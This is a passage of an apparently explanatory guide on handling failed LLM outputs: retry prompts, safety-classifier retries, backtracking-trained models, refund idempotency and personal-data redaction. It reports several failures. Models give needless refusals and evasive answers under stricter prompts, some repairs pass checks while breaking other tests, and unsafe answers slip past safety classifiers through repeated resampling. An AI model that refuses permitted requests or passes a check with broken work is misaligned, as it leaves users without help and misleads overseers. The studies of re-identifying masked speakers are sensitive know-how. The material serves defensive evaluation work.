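Aphale and Singh next tested whether the text had to match the failure. Recovery was 86.1 per cent both when they chose texts from failures with other labels on the same task and when they used one fixed text per task. Brief advice about the task apparently helped, and they found no sign that it had to diagnose the model's own mistake. Some extra text did worse than a redraw. Repeating rules already in the prompt gave 61.1 per cent recovery, and supplying all the suitable texts at once did 36 points worse than a redraw in an earlier round with different closing instructions.

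The advice also has to suit the task. The template feedback included an instruction to grasp objects at the centre, which is right for a cube but wrong for a nut that the robot had to pick up by its rim. On the nut task, redraws recovered 97.5 per cent of failures and the template feedback recovered 82.5 per cent.

Showing the model its rejected output may do harm. When Aphale and Singh included the failed program and asked for an edit, recovery dropped to 21.4 per cent, though the old program may not be the only cause because the prompt's instruction also changed. Isume and colleagues, whose feedback also kept the failed design, suspect that a model stays close to its first idea even when told to start afresh. But Ye and colleagues' retries did no worse when they included a transcript of the failed attempt. None of these studies tested the shop's kind of failure, a short JSON object with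 one bad field, where the shop wants to keep most of the old output. Until someone tests that case, it makes sense to try the retry prompt both with and without the rejected output.

Ye and colleagues compared several ways of describing the failure. Compared with a redraw, a transcript raised the share of fixed bugs by 9.4 points, a lesson written by the model by 7.2, an automatic digest of the test errors by 5.5, and the lesson and digest together by 9.9. None of these gains was significant. An interim analysis of the first 46 tasks had put the transcript's gain at 18.6 points, which appeared significant, but the transcript did worse than a redraw on the remaining 29 tasks. A small pilot could easily have given a misleading result.

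In a follow-up, telling the model only that its last attempt had failed made no significant difference. Retries with the transcript fixed 12.2 percentage points more failures than retries with this notice. That was the only significant result among twelve comparisons, and technical problems had cut that run short. The transcript may have helped by making the model less likely to finish without changing any source file. In the main study, this happened in 31 per cent of redraws and 14 per cent of retries with the transcript.

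### When a retry passes and is still wrong

A retry is another chance for a bad output to pass the check. In Rykhtik's study, 25 of the 69 Ornith programs that the check accepted were wrong, as were 11 of the 62 it accepted from Gemma. For 16 of the 40 Python tasks, the check had no examples to run and could test little more than whether the code loaded and defined the right function.

Most of these misses happened on first attempts, so no retry followed. Even if every retry had produced a correct program, Ornith could have reached only 76.4 per cent and Gemma 87.5. When the check accepted one of Ornith's retries, the program was wrong more often (8 of 15) than when it accepted a first attempt (17 of 54), perhaps because the retries all came from tasks that Ornith had already failed once. Gemma's retries did not have this problem, with 2 wrong out of 13. A team with results like Ornith's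 would gain more from a better check than from a higher retry limit.

Feedback can also lead a model to pass the check but break other behaviour. After seeing their main results, Ye and colleagues ran the successful repairs against each project's full test suite. Of the 54 repairs from a redraw, 3 failed other tests that the official fix passes. The figure was 11 of 71 after a retry with the transcript, 16 of 72 with the lesson and digest together, and 3 of 67 with the model's lesson alone, which passed on no test output directly. The counts are small, but it is plausible that showing a model test output leads to more of these failures. When repairs that failed other tests were no longer counted, the transcript's gain over a redraw fell from 9.4 points to 5.0.

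In the shop example, a model given the message "The limit is 60" might drop the road closure, just as code that truncates the text would. The retry prompt includes an instruction to keep the condition, but the schema cannot check whether the model followed it.

### Giving the guidance at the start

If fixed advice works as well as a diagnosis, there is little reason to withhold it until a failure. Aphale and Singh tested this on the 700 cube scenes. With the advice in the first prompt, 36.9 per cent of first programs worked, up from 19.3. Within six attempts, 92.4 per cent of scenes were solved, compared with 89.6 when feedback was added after each failure, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giving the advice early used fewer tokens per solved scene, 2,087 instead of 2,578. The first prompt also had a longer general instruction than usual, which may explain some of the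 gain.

Indukuri and Agrawal saw something similar with résumés. Without safeguards, GPT-4.1-nano made 62 detected errors in 25 rewrites, such as listing technologies that did not exist when the candidate held the job. Firm rules in the prompt, without checks or retries, reduced the count to zero. Their full system, with checks and retries, had 3 errors, 2 of which they attributed to an oversensitive detector. They tested the rules alone on only one model, at temperature zero, so checks may still be necessary with other models or settings.

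The shop can use its log of retry messages to improve the first prompt. If half of the retries concern the 60-character limit, that limit belongs at the top of the original instructions. But the shop should not add every message it has logged, because the robot programs did so badly when given all the advice at once.

### When the model can't do the task

For some inputs, *p* is close to zero however clear the message is. *Less Is More* describes a word-guessing game in which a model on the player's phone was supposed to invent the secret word, its category, its difficulty and hints. The models had 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and could not reliably count letters, so they produced words of the wrong length despite explicit instructions. The developer tried stricter prompts and retries that described the failure. He eventually took the words from a prepared list and had the model write only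 three short hints, with fixed code to supply hints if it failed.

The shop could divide its task in a similar way. Counting characters is awkward for a model that reads and writes in tokens, so the prompt could ask for at most eight words while the code still enforces the 60-character limit. The shop could also fill in the status field from its database and have the model write only the reply.

Retrying can't supply a fact that is missing from the source. If the order record contains no delivery time, requiring a value in the retry message encourages the kind of invention that Usman found. If the model answers "insufficient evidence", the program should accept that without a retry.

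### When a tool has already acted

A failed attempt can leave effects behind. Aphale and Singh reset the robot's scene to its starting state before every retry, and Ye and colleagues restored the original files. Their recovery rates therefore don't cover systems that have to continue from the state the failed attempt left.

Suppose the shop's assistant can issue refunds through a tool. The model calls the tool, the shop pays the customer 20 pounds, and the model then writes a confirmation that is too long. If the program runs the whole exchange again, the model may call the refund tool a second time, giving the customer 40 pounds in total.

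The shop can avoid this by checking the arguments of a tool call before running the tool. If the amount has the wrong format, a retry is safe because no money has moved yet. After the refund has gone through, the program should put the tool's result into the retry prompt, withhold the refund tool and ask only for a new confirmation. Tools that only read data, such as an order lookup, can usually run again without harm.

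Timeouts are harder to handle because the payment may or may not have gone through. Many payment services accept an idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the result of the first instead of paying again. The shop's code should create the key and store it with the order, since a model might generate a different one on each attempt.

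The key must identify the refund, not the attempt. If the shop put an attempt number in the key, every retry would count as a new refund, and the customer could be refunded twice. An attempt number is useful when a retry should produce something new, such as another draft. FrameX, for example, identifies each request by its name and arguments and carries it out at most once in a run, so a second attempt at drafting a rule needs a new attempt number to go through.

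If a service accepts no such key, the program can at least avoid automatically resending a request that may already have gone through. Rykhtik's data-collection program recorded each model request before sending it. If an interruption left it unclear whether a request had gone out, the program halted instead of resending it. The shop could do the same with refunds and have staff look up the payment before anyone tries again.

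## Retrying with a stricter prompt after a safety failure

A safety check has to judge meaning, whereas a schema validator applies a rule with a definite answer, such as a 60-character limit. Most safety checks are classifiers, models that estimate how likely a text is to be harmful and reject it above a set threshold. These estimates are sometimes wrong. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a guard model called LR-Guard missed 3.30 per cent of the harmful items in one benchmark and rejected 9.05 per cent of the harmless ones. LR-Guard also rejected 4.00 per cent of harmless prompts that contained alarming language.

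Retrying after a safety failure gives the model another chance to write a safe answer, but it may instead write an unsafe one that the check misses.

### What repeated checking selects

Suppose the shop sells household cleaners. A customer writes that bleach has not cleared her drain and asks what to pour in next. The model tends to recommend an acidic cleaner, which releases chlorine gas when mixed with bleach. Assume that its answer is unsafe 90 per cent of the time, and that the check misses 10 per cent of unsafe answers and wrongly rejects 3 per cent of safe ones.

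One attempt releases an unsafe answer with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 9.0 per cent and a safe one with probability 0.1 × 0.97 = 9.7 per cent. The check rejects the other 81.3 per cent. If the shop redraws after every rejection, each attempt has the same odds, so 9.0 / (9.0 + 9.7) = 48.1 per cent of accepted answers are unsafe, however many attempts each one takes.

In general, if each attempt releases an unsafe answer with probability *b* and a safe one with probability *g*, then *k* attempts release an unsafe answer with probability

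*b* / (*b* + *g*) × (1 − (1 − *b* − *g*)^*k*).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the corresponding formula for correct answers. The last row of the table assumes that the shop uses a stricter prompt for both retries and that this lowers the unsafe share from 90 to 30 per cent.

| Attempts | Unsafe answer released | Safe answer released | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.7% | 81.3% |
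| 3, same prompt | 22.3% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| 10, same prompt | 42.1% | 45.3% | 12.6% |
| Unlimited, same prompt | 48.1% | 51.9% | 0% |
| 3, stricter prompt on both retries | 12.1% | 81.0% | 6.9% |

The check is as accurate on the tenth attempt as on the first, but each new unsafe answer is another chance for it to miss, and a single miss lets an unsafe answer through. Resampling doesn't improve the model either. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for solving mathematics problems step by step, shows that resampling until a score passes a fixed threshold gives the model's usual output with the rejected candidates removed, so the unsafe answers that the check misses remain.

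Most prompts are much easier than this one. Suppose 99 prompts in 100 are ordinary and get unsafe answers 1 per cent of the time, and the other is like the drain question. Allowing three attempts instead of one raises the overall rate of unsafe releases from 0.19 to 0.33 per cent. Nearly all the increase comes from the difficult prompts, which account for 18 per cent of first retries and 82 per cent of second ones.

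*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same concentration in code. Models wrote programs until one passed a basic set of tests, and a larger set was then used to check whether it was correct. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts were on hard tasks, where a program that passed the basic tests was more likely to be wrong.

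Stroebl and his co-authors also weighed the harm of wrong programs against the benefit of correct ones. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the harm was great enough, the best limit was zero. These were older models writing code, but the reasoning carries over to the shop. If a canned response counts as zero, a redraw is worthwhile only if an unsafe answer does less than 9.7 / 9.0 = 1.08 times as much harm as a safe one does good. A retry with the stricter prompt is worthwhile up to a ratio of about 23. For advice that could fill a kitchen with chlorine, the ratio may well be higher than that, since a customer who gets the canned response can still phone.

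A system that retries can also use a stricter threshold for its check than one that doesn't, because a later attempt can make up for a false alarm but not for a miss. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes two filters with an adjustable threshold. Suppose a lower, stricter threshold cuts misses on the drain question from 10 to 5 per cent and raises false alarms from 3 to 10 per cent. Over three attempts with the same prompt, unsafe releases fall from 22.3 to 11.8 per cent, while safe releases fall only from 24.0 to 23.5 per cent.

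Iyengar's data on software agents fit this. With a single attempt, using a model to judge the agents' code changes reduced the share of solved problems from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because it rejected correct changes and nothing replaced them. His planning method therefore used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. The shop should still filter when it makes only one attempt, because Iyengar's scoring treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, and a wrong answer that leads a customer to make chlorine gas is much worse.

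### When the check's errors are not independent

The calculation assumed that the check has a fresh 10 per cent chance of missing each unsafe answer, but real misses cluster on particular prompts. Suppose that the check accepts every unsafe answer on one difficult prompt in ten, perhaps because it fails to detect that the two products react, and accepts none on the other nine. The average miss rate is still 10 per cent, and one attempt still releases an unsafe answer 9.0 per cent of the time. Three attempts now give the same 9.0 per cent, because an unsafe first answer to a difficult prompt is released without a retry, and retries on the other prompts can release only safe answers.

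So a team that knows only its average miss rate can't tell whether three attempts will release unsafe answers to 9 per cent of such prompts or 22 per cent. To find out, it has to sample several answers to each difficult prompt and see whether the check's misses are concentrated on the same prompts. If they are, a stricter retry prompt won't help with the worst cases, because the check accepts the unsafe first answer and no retry follows.

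False alarms also tend to recur across retries of the same request. A check triggered by the word "chlorine" may reject every answer that warns the customer about it. More attempts then only add delay, and the stricter threshold loses its advantage.

Another assumption was that the check works equally well on answers to the stricter prompt. It may do worse, because a stricter prompt probably removes the blatant violations first and leaves the subtle ones. Iyengar found a comparable pattern across 17 models that wrote code. The basic tests accepted 1.5 per cent of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 per cent from the much stronger GPT-4o. If the check missed 30 per cent of the unsafe answers that remained, unsafe releases would rise from 12.1 to 18.0 per cent. The stricter prompt would still beat plain redraws, but by much less than in the table.

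Whether a second check helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge model with a majority vote of nine calls, drawing from a pool of eight judges. On a set of science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones. On a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and the majority accepted slightly more wrong answers than a single call did (53.4 per cent instead of 50.7). None of these were safety checks, so the shop would have to test its own pair of checks.

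### What a stricter prompt can say

For the drain question, the shop could add this to its original instructions:

```
Do not recommend pouring in another cleaning product, and do not
recommend combining products.

You may suggest a plunger, a drain snake, the instructions on the label, or a plumber. If the customer may already have mixed products, tell her to leave the room, air it out and call poison control.

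Answer the question she asked. If you cannot answer part of it
safely, say which part.
```

The first paragraph states the rule in terms of this task, because "Be safe" would not specify what was wrong. The second lists help that is still allowed, so that the model can write something other than a refusal. The third instructs the model to disclose anything it leaves out.

The retry prompt doesn't include a claim that the previous answer was dangerous, because that claim would usually be false and might lead the model to refuse a harmless request. In the mixed traffic described above, 63 per cent of the answers that the check rejects on the first attempt are safe. Ordinary prompts are so common that their false alarms outnumber the real violations.

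The evidence on added instructions is mostly indirect. The studies of résumés and robot programs tested instructions about correctness, so they don't show how much a safety instruction would reduce the share of unsafe outputs. The fall from 90 to 30 per cent is an assumption that the shop should replace with its own measurement.

### Needless refusals and evasive answers

*Safe responses matter* (2026) studies guardrails for models that take images as well as text. It finds that guardrails applied to the request improve safety but cause needless refusals, because they are applied without checking the actual output. A stricter prompt shares some of this weakness, since it takes effect before the new answer exists. Using it only after an output has failed a check limits needless refusals to the requests that are retried, though many of those are harmless.

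*FreoStream* (2026) distinguishes two ways a user can lose a good answer. The model may decline a harmless request, or an external guardrail may block a model that would have helped. A stricter retry can add the first problem to the second. For example, the check wrongly rejects a good answer about drains, and the stricter prompt then causes the model to refuse. The refusal passes the check, so the log shows a rejection followed by an accepted answer, which looks like a successful retry.

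Evasive answers are harder to count than refusals. The grading instructions in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) distinguish direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer an alternative without answering the question. "Regular cleaning keeps drains healthy" is an indirect refusal, and a safety check accepts it because it contains nothing harmful.

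The safe releases in the table (81.0 per cent) may therefore include many useless answers. If a third of the safe answers from the two retries were refusals or evasions, only 57 per cent of customers would get a safe answer that helped them. The shop also needs to measure whether accepted replies answer the question, separately for first attempts and retries, because a prompt that makes the model refuse everything would score best on safety alone.

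### Rejected text in the conversation history

Showing the model its rejected output can make sense after a format failure, but after a safety failure that text can itself cause the next rejection. Many checks read the whole conversation, including any rejected text left in it, because a message that looks harmless may be harmful in context.

In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain that Anthropic runs its own safety classifiers on every request to the model. If a program resubmits a refused request to the same model, the classifiers block it again because the refused content is still in the history. They advise switching to the fallback model and staying there for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic tunes these classifiers to be conservative, and they sometimes block harmless technical work, so a program that keeps resubmitting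 can leave a user stuck over a harmless request.

One of IBM's filters has a similar effect. It uses Granite Guardian, a model that reads the complete chat history, and once it has flagged a message as a risk, all later messages fail the check. The filter checks only what users write, not the shop's replies. But if it wrongly flagged the customer's question about bleach, it would also reject her next message, even one that only asked about opening hours. The shop would have to tell her to start a new conversation.

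For its own output check, the shop can keep two records. The conversation it sends to the model and the check should contain only what the customer wrote and what she received. A separate log can hold the rejected answers for staff. The stricter prompt then describes the rule without quoting the answer that broke it. If the rejected advice about acid stays in the history after a successful retry, the model may use it three messages later, when the stricter prompt is no longer there.

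### Models trained to take back an unsafe answer

A retry by the surrounding program starts after the model has finished its answer. Some researchers have instead trained models to detect an unsafe answer while writing it and start again.

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a special reset token. When a model writes it, the program discards everything before it and shows the user only what follows. They first trained the models on examples in which an unsafe opening led to the reset token and a safe answer, then on pairs of responses that favoured a reset after unsafe text and discouraged one after safe text. The first stage alone did little because the models rarely used the token.

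After both training stages, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 1.5 per cent of 1,033 harmful prompts. Versions trained on the same data without the reset token did so for 5.2 or 5.3 per cent, depending on the training stage. The model reset on about half of these prompts, which the researchers took as a sign that some resets discarded safe text. The first useful word arrived about a second later on average on this test set. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

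The same experiment also tested a retry that a program can make, which is to draw two answers from the ordinary model and keep the safer one. With random sampling, the ordinary Llama model gave unsafe answers 14.4 per cent of the time and the backtracking model 2.8 per cent. Keeping the safer of two ordinary answers still left more than 2.8 per cent unsafe. If all prompts had been equally difficult, both answers would have been unsafe only 2.1 per cent of the time, so some prompts must have produced unsafe answers repeatedly. But the classifier that labelled the answers had also filtered the training data. Any unsafe answer it missed counted as safe, so we can't tell from the results how much backtracking favours unsafe answers that the classifier misses.

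Restarting an answer from the beginning is wasteful when only one sentence is at fault. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) makes this criticism of both resets and programs that regenerate a whole answer after a filter flags it. Its method, BSAFE, can return to any point in the text and replace the faulty part.

Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) simplified the step in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*. Their models write one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete, then continue the reply. The program removes those tokens before the user sees them, which requires only a small buffer when the reply is streaming. During training, a separate critic model scored each answer. It deducted 1 point for leaving a violation in place and 0.5 for a needless deletion, and it scored a good correction as high as an answer that was clean from the start.

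On harmful queries from a set of chat logs, ordinary versions of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models gave harmful answers 24 to 28 per cent of the time, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for the trained versions. When the researchers prevented one trained model from deleting anything, its rate rose from 1 to 18 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the deletions. Training with a much weaker critic, which was right on 82 per cent of test cases instead of about 98, still reduced the rate to 2 to 4 per cent. Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics hardly changed. Those benchmarks don't measure needless refusals, so it is unknown whether the trained models refuse more harmless questions, such as one about drains.

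*Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) describes a method that needs no training. The program periodically has the model check whether its text so far is harmful. If the text is judged harmful, the program returns to the last point judged harmless and samples again, or gives a safe fallback response. But a model that fails to avoid a danger may also fail to notice it. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to recover from an unsafe line of thought. In its worked examples, the recovered answer is a refusal.

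The shop can't use most of these methods directly because it rents its model from a vendor and can't retrain it. Sel and colleagues used about 800 GPU hours on each model. If the vendor has trained its model this way, the shop benefits without doing anything, but it still needs an output check and a plan for answers that fail it.

### When the check accepts nothing

Even with the stricter prompt, 6.9 per cent of the drain conversations have no accepted answer after three attempts. Uscidda and colleagues compare four things that a system can do at this point. Their program solves a mathematics problem one step at a time, and a second model scores each proposed step. If it accepts none of 32 candidates, the program can:

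- stop, and return a default such as "I don't know";
- take the best rejected candidate, the one with the highest score, and continue from it;
- step back, delete the previous step and try that one again;
- restart the whole solution.

On 500 problems with a strict threshold, stepping back gave more correct answers than restarting and used fewer tokens. Stopping or taking the best rejected candidate used even fewer tokens but was less accurate.

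If the shop's system restarts, it generates the whole reply again, with the risks already described. To step back, it has to check the reply in parts so that it knows which part was still acceptable. If it stops, it sends a canned response.

Taking the best rejected candidate makes sense in mathematics, where a step that scores just under a strict threshold may well be right and a wrong step leads only to a wrong answer. It doesn't suit a safety check, because the shop would be sending the customer text that had failed its own check. The check would then only rank candidates, with no minimum score. When every candidate is unsafe, the one with the highest score may just be the one whose danger is hardest for the classifier to detect.

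After three failed attempts at the drain question with the original prompt, there is a 1.1 per cent chance that at least one of the three rejected answers is safe. With the stricter prompt on both retries, the chance is 14 per cent. On an ordinary prompt, the rejections are more likely to be false alarms, and the best rejected answer would usually be harmless. But the system can't tell which kind of prompt it has, so the customer gets the service line. A member of staff can look through the log for good answers that the check rejected and use them to adjust the threshold.

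## Redacting part of the output

If the only problem with a reply is an eight-character phone number, redacting those characters is much faster than a retry. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares four ways of removing personal details from résumés before a model reads them. The fastest method that found every detail took a median of 13 milliseconds, while the model call took about nine seconds.

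### Making the edit

For the shop's reply, the procedure has four steps:

1. The detector finds the offending spans. It reports where each one starts and ends and what type of detail it is, here a phone number. If two spans overlap, as when an e-mail address contains a name, the program merges them.
2. The program chooses a replacement. Deleting only the digits would leave "our driver Daniel, on , and should reach you by six", so it deletes the whole phrase ", on 555 0142,". If there are several spans, it works from the end of the text to the beginning, because each edit shifts the position of everything after it.
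3. It runs all the checks again on the edited text.
4. It records that it made an edit, and of what type.

The customer then reads "Your parcel is with our driver Daniel and should reach you by six."

The second check can catch a faulty edit, such as one that removed only half of a number, but if it uses the same detector, it will miss whatever the first check missed. It can also flag a correct edit. OpenAI (2026) warns that its Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal data, sometimes flags placeholders and hashes that resemble passwords. The shop's program therefore needs to recognize its own replacements.

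### Deletion, tags, pseudonyms and hashes

Suppose a model summarizes a phone call for a shop's records: "Maria Keller ordered a kettle for Tom Reid. Call Maria, not Tom, on 555 0187." The shop wants to remove the names and the number.

| Replacement | Edited record | What it preserves and reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | ordered a kettle for . Call , not , on . | Preserves the order only. The gaps reveal that something is missing. |
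| Typed tag | {NAME} ordered a kettle for {NAME}. Call {NAME}, not {NAME}, on {PHONE}. | Preserves the type of each detail, but not whom to call. |
| Numbered tag | {NAME_1} ordered a kettle for {NAME_2}. Call {NAME_1}, not {NAME_2}, on {PHONE_1}. | Also preserves who is who within the record. |
| Consistent pseudonym | Anna Berg ordered a kettle for Paul Lind. Call Anna, not Paul, on 555 0123. | Preserves who is who and reads naturally, but hides the edit. |
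| Hash | 8f3a ordered a kettle for c21e. Call 8f3a, not c21e, on 77b0. | Preserves who is who across records, and so reveals which records concern the same person. |

A hash is a code that a fixed formula computes from a text, and the same text always gives the same code. (The hashes in the table are made up and shortened.) Hashes are useful for counting how many calls came from one customer, but they are a poor way to hide phone numbers. There are only ten million seven-digit numbers, so anyone who knows the formula can hash them all and look for a match. A formula that also uses a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

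Replacing names consistently requires keeping track of earlier replacements. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, keeps a map from each real name to its invented one and starts a new map for each sample, so that nobody can link two samples through a shared pseudonym. The map matches exact strings, so "Maria" and "Maria Keller" would count as two people unless the program connected them first. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) adds that a substitute should be of the same kind as the original, so that a Chinese name is not replaced with an American one.

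Pseudonyms work well when software will read the text next. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that realistic pseudonyms kept 94.85 per cent of the meaning by an automatic measure of similarity, compared with 81.59 per cent for placeholders. A model that tried to recover the original values recovered none from the pseudonyms and 1.53 per cent from the placeholders. But similarity is a poor guide to whether a text is safe to act on, because an invented phone number looks much like the real one and may belong to a stranger.

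In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured when invented values do harm. They took 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each, either removed the sensitive details or replaced them with invented ones, and had a second model rate the answers. Removal had its largest advantage, 14.04 points on the rating model's scale, when the user wanted a task carried out and the detail concerned health. In those cases, the answering model treated the invented illness as a fact. Replacement scored 1.64 points higher than removal when the user wanted a supportive conversation, where an invented illness at least let the model respond with sympathy.

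Those edits were to prompts, but the same reasoning applies to an output that someone will act on. The customer with the late parcel is better off with no driver's number than with a false one. For the call record, numbered tags such as {PHONE_1} are probably the best choice, since they distinguish the two people and nobody will mistake them for real phone numbers.

### Telling the next program about the edit

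Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* runs a personal-data check on a sentence in which John Doe gives his name and e-mail address. The log-only action leaves the text unchanged, and the field `validation_passed` is false. The *fix* action changes the text to "Hello, my name is `<PERSON>` and my email is `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>`", and `validation_passed` is true.

The flag is accurate because it describes the edited text. But a program that reads only the flag can't distinguish this output from one that never contained personal data. It would have to search the text for the tags, which a person would notice, and it would find none if the personal data had been deleted or replaced with a pseudonym instead.

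The result object also contains the model's original text. The shop's code can compare the two versions, add a field such as `"edited": true`, and pass on only the edited version. It should not leave the comparison to the next program, because that program would then need the original text, which includes the phone number.

A useful record includes more than the fact that an edit took place. OpenAI's Privacy Filter can produce a report that counts the redacted details by type and lists each one's position, original text and placeholder. If the shop copies that report into an ordinary log, the log will contain everything the shop just removed. The shop should store the type and position of each detail and either leave out the original text or restrict who can read it.

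Even a detailed report from a check may be incomplete. In the last example on Guardrails AI's page, the code prints the flagged spans, and the list includes John Doe's name but not his e-mail address.

Counting the edits also helps the shop find their cause. If most of them remove drivers' numbers, the shop can leave those numbers out of the order record it gives the model.

### When a field disappears

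Deleting a few words from a sentence usually leaves a sentence that a person can understand. Programs are less forgiving. Suppose a clinic's model summarizes a patient's message as structured output:

```
{"patient": "P-318",
 "allergies": ["penicillin"],
 "request": "antibiotic for a throat infection"}
```

Suppose a privacy check flags a patient's allergy as sensitive health data, and the system removes the `allergies` field from the output. If the schema requires that field, the object is now invalid, and the system must handle a second failure. If the field is optional, the object passes, but the program that suggests an antibiotic may treat the missing field as "no known allergies". An empty list would be worse, because it would record that the patient has no allergies. A pseudonym such as "latex" would hide the real allergy and record a false one.

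The schema needs a separate state for withheld values, such as `{"status": "withheld"}`, because neither of the states Ferguson and colleagues distinguish, a null field and an absent one, indicates that a value existed. The receiving program has to stop and request human input when it finds a withheld value. If that program is entitled to receive allergy data, the clinic should change the policy rather than redact the field.

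Other edits break the object more visibly. The tag {DATE} is not a valid date, so it will fail validation in a field with a date format. If the program removes one of three items from a list but doesn't update a neighbouring field that gives the number of items as 3, that count will be wrong.

The program should also parse the JSON before it edits anything, change only the values, and write the object back out. Editing the raw text can remove a quotation mark along with a name and make the whole object unreadable. Parsing also helps the detector, because JSON can represent letters as numeric codes, which hide a name from a detector that reads the raw text. For this reason, according to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, the LiteLLM gateway, which passes requests between applications and models, decodes the arguments of a tool call before it scans them.

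### How often something gets through

If a detector finds each personal detail with probability *r*, independently of the others, it finds all *n* details in a text with probability *r*^*n*. A detector that finds 95 per cent of details therefore finds all four in a text with four details 0.95^4 ≈ 81.5 per cent of the time. About 185 in 1,000 such texts still contain at least one personal detail after redaction.

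| Details in the text | Detector finds 99% | Detector finds 95% | Detector finds 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% clean | 95.0% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 81.5% | 35.2% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 59.9% | 7.3% |
| 24 | 78.6% | 29.2% | 0.2% |

Real misses are not independent, but this matters less than one might expect for short texts. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of details and each text contains four. If all the misses fall in the same texts, 95 per cent of texts are clean. If no text contains more than one miss, 80 per cent are clean. Assuming independence gives about 81 per cent, which is near the bottom of that range and so is sensible to plan with. A bigger danger is that the detector catches a much smaller share of details in the shop's own texts than its vendor advertises.

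Detection rates vary enormously. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, tested five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal detail. For highly sensitive details, a group that includes allergies, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, the rates were:

- 7 per cent for Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool that combines text patterns with a small model for recognizing names
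- 42 per cent for GLiNER, a small multilingual model
- 57 per cent for OpenAI's Privacy Filter, largely through its broad labels for account and identity numbers
- 74 per cent for GPT-4.1
- 77 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The gap was as wide for partial details, such as an initial with a surname or the last four digits of a card. Presidio found 2 per cent of these, GPT-4.1 found 78 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 found 84 per cent. Vats and colleagues caution that invented records may state a religion or an illness more plainly than real people do, which would inflate the language models' scores.

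Yet Presidio caught every personal detail in the résumé example from *Redacting Personal Data*. Both results can be right, because a résumé consists largely of names, addresses and phone numbers, which Presidio was built to find. A clinic that chose Presidio because of the résumé test would know almost nothing about how well it detects allergies.

Names are difficult for every kind of detector. In the résumé test, text patterns alone caught 88.9 per cent of details but missed every name that had not been supplied to the program in advance. All five detectors in *REDACT* did poorly at separating given names from family names. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) also cites earlier evidence that many older name-recognition tools work better for some demographic groups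 than for others.

The language of the text matters too, much more for some tools than for others. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) redacted texts about invented Americans and then had GPT-4.1 try to recover the missing details. They counted a person as identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details that probably fewer than five people in the United States shared them all.

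| Redaction tool | Identified, English | Identified, Spanish | Identified, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presidio | 48% | 88% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt from Anthropic | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Azure Language | 16% | 14% | 14% |

Azure's figures were low, but it also removed a lot of harmless text. Presidio was tested on only 50 texts each in Spanish and Chinese, but its decline is far too large to be chance. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) also found low detection rates across 13 regional settings. Name-recognition models found 36.2 per cent of personal details, language models given no examples found 43.7 per cent, and a hybrid system found 60.5 per cent. The hybrid had an advantage because its designers had built it for the types of detail in the test.

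*RAT-Bench* also offers a rough check on the formula. A tool called TEM, which randomly swaps words for similar ones, missed 33 per cent of identifiers in texts that contained only one. For texts with five identifiers, the formula predicts that 86 per cent will still contain at least one, and the attacker identified 94 per cent of the people. The test drew from only six types of identifier, so almost every text with five of them probably included a type that TEM handles badly.

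### Identifying people from what remains

Even if a detector caught every name and number, some people would still be identifiable. If the shop's reply described the driver as "the one who used to keep goal for the town's football club", many customers could name him. Removing that detail may not be enough. Liu and colleagues point out that some statements imply others, so if a text says someone is a student, deleting the sentence about her studies hides very little.

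In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested how much current models can infer. They generated interview transcripts based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit, and removed direct identifiers. They had twelve configurations of language models, all but one with web search, try to identify the speakers. This table shows the average success rate on 143 transcripts after various further edits.

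| Further edit | Characters changed | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names and other entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Presidio masks, then a model paraphrases | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| A trained model selects identifying passages for removal | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| A model replaces known details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After Presidio's masking, at least one of the twelve configurations still identified the speaker in 85.3 per cent of the transcripts. Ordinary phrases were enough, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a period of time. The risk to an average customer is lower than these figures, because the speakers all had a public presence online and Wen and Li chose only transcripts whose speaker at least one configuration had already identified. But masking the name clearly gives little protection when a text is about someone with a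 website and an unusual job.

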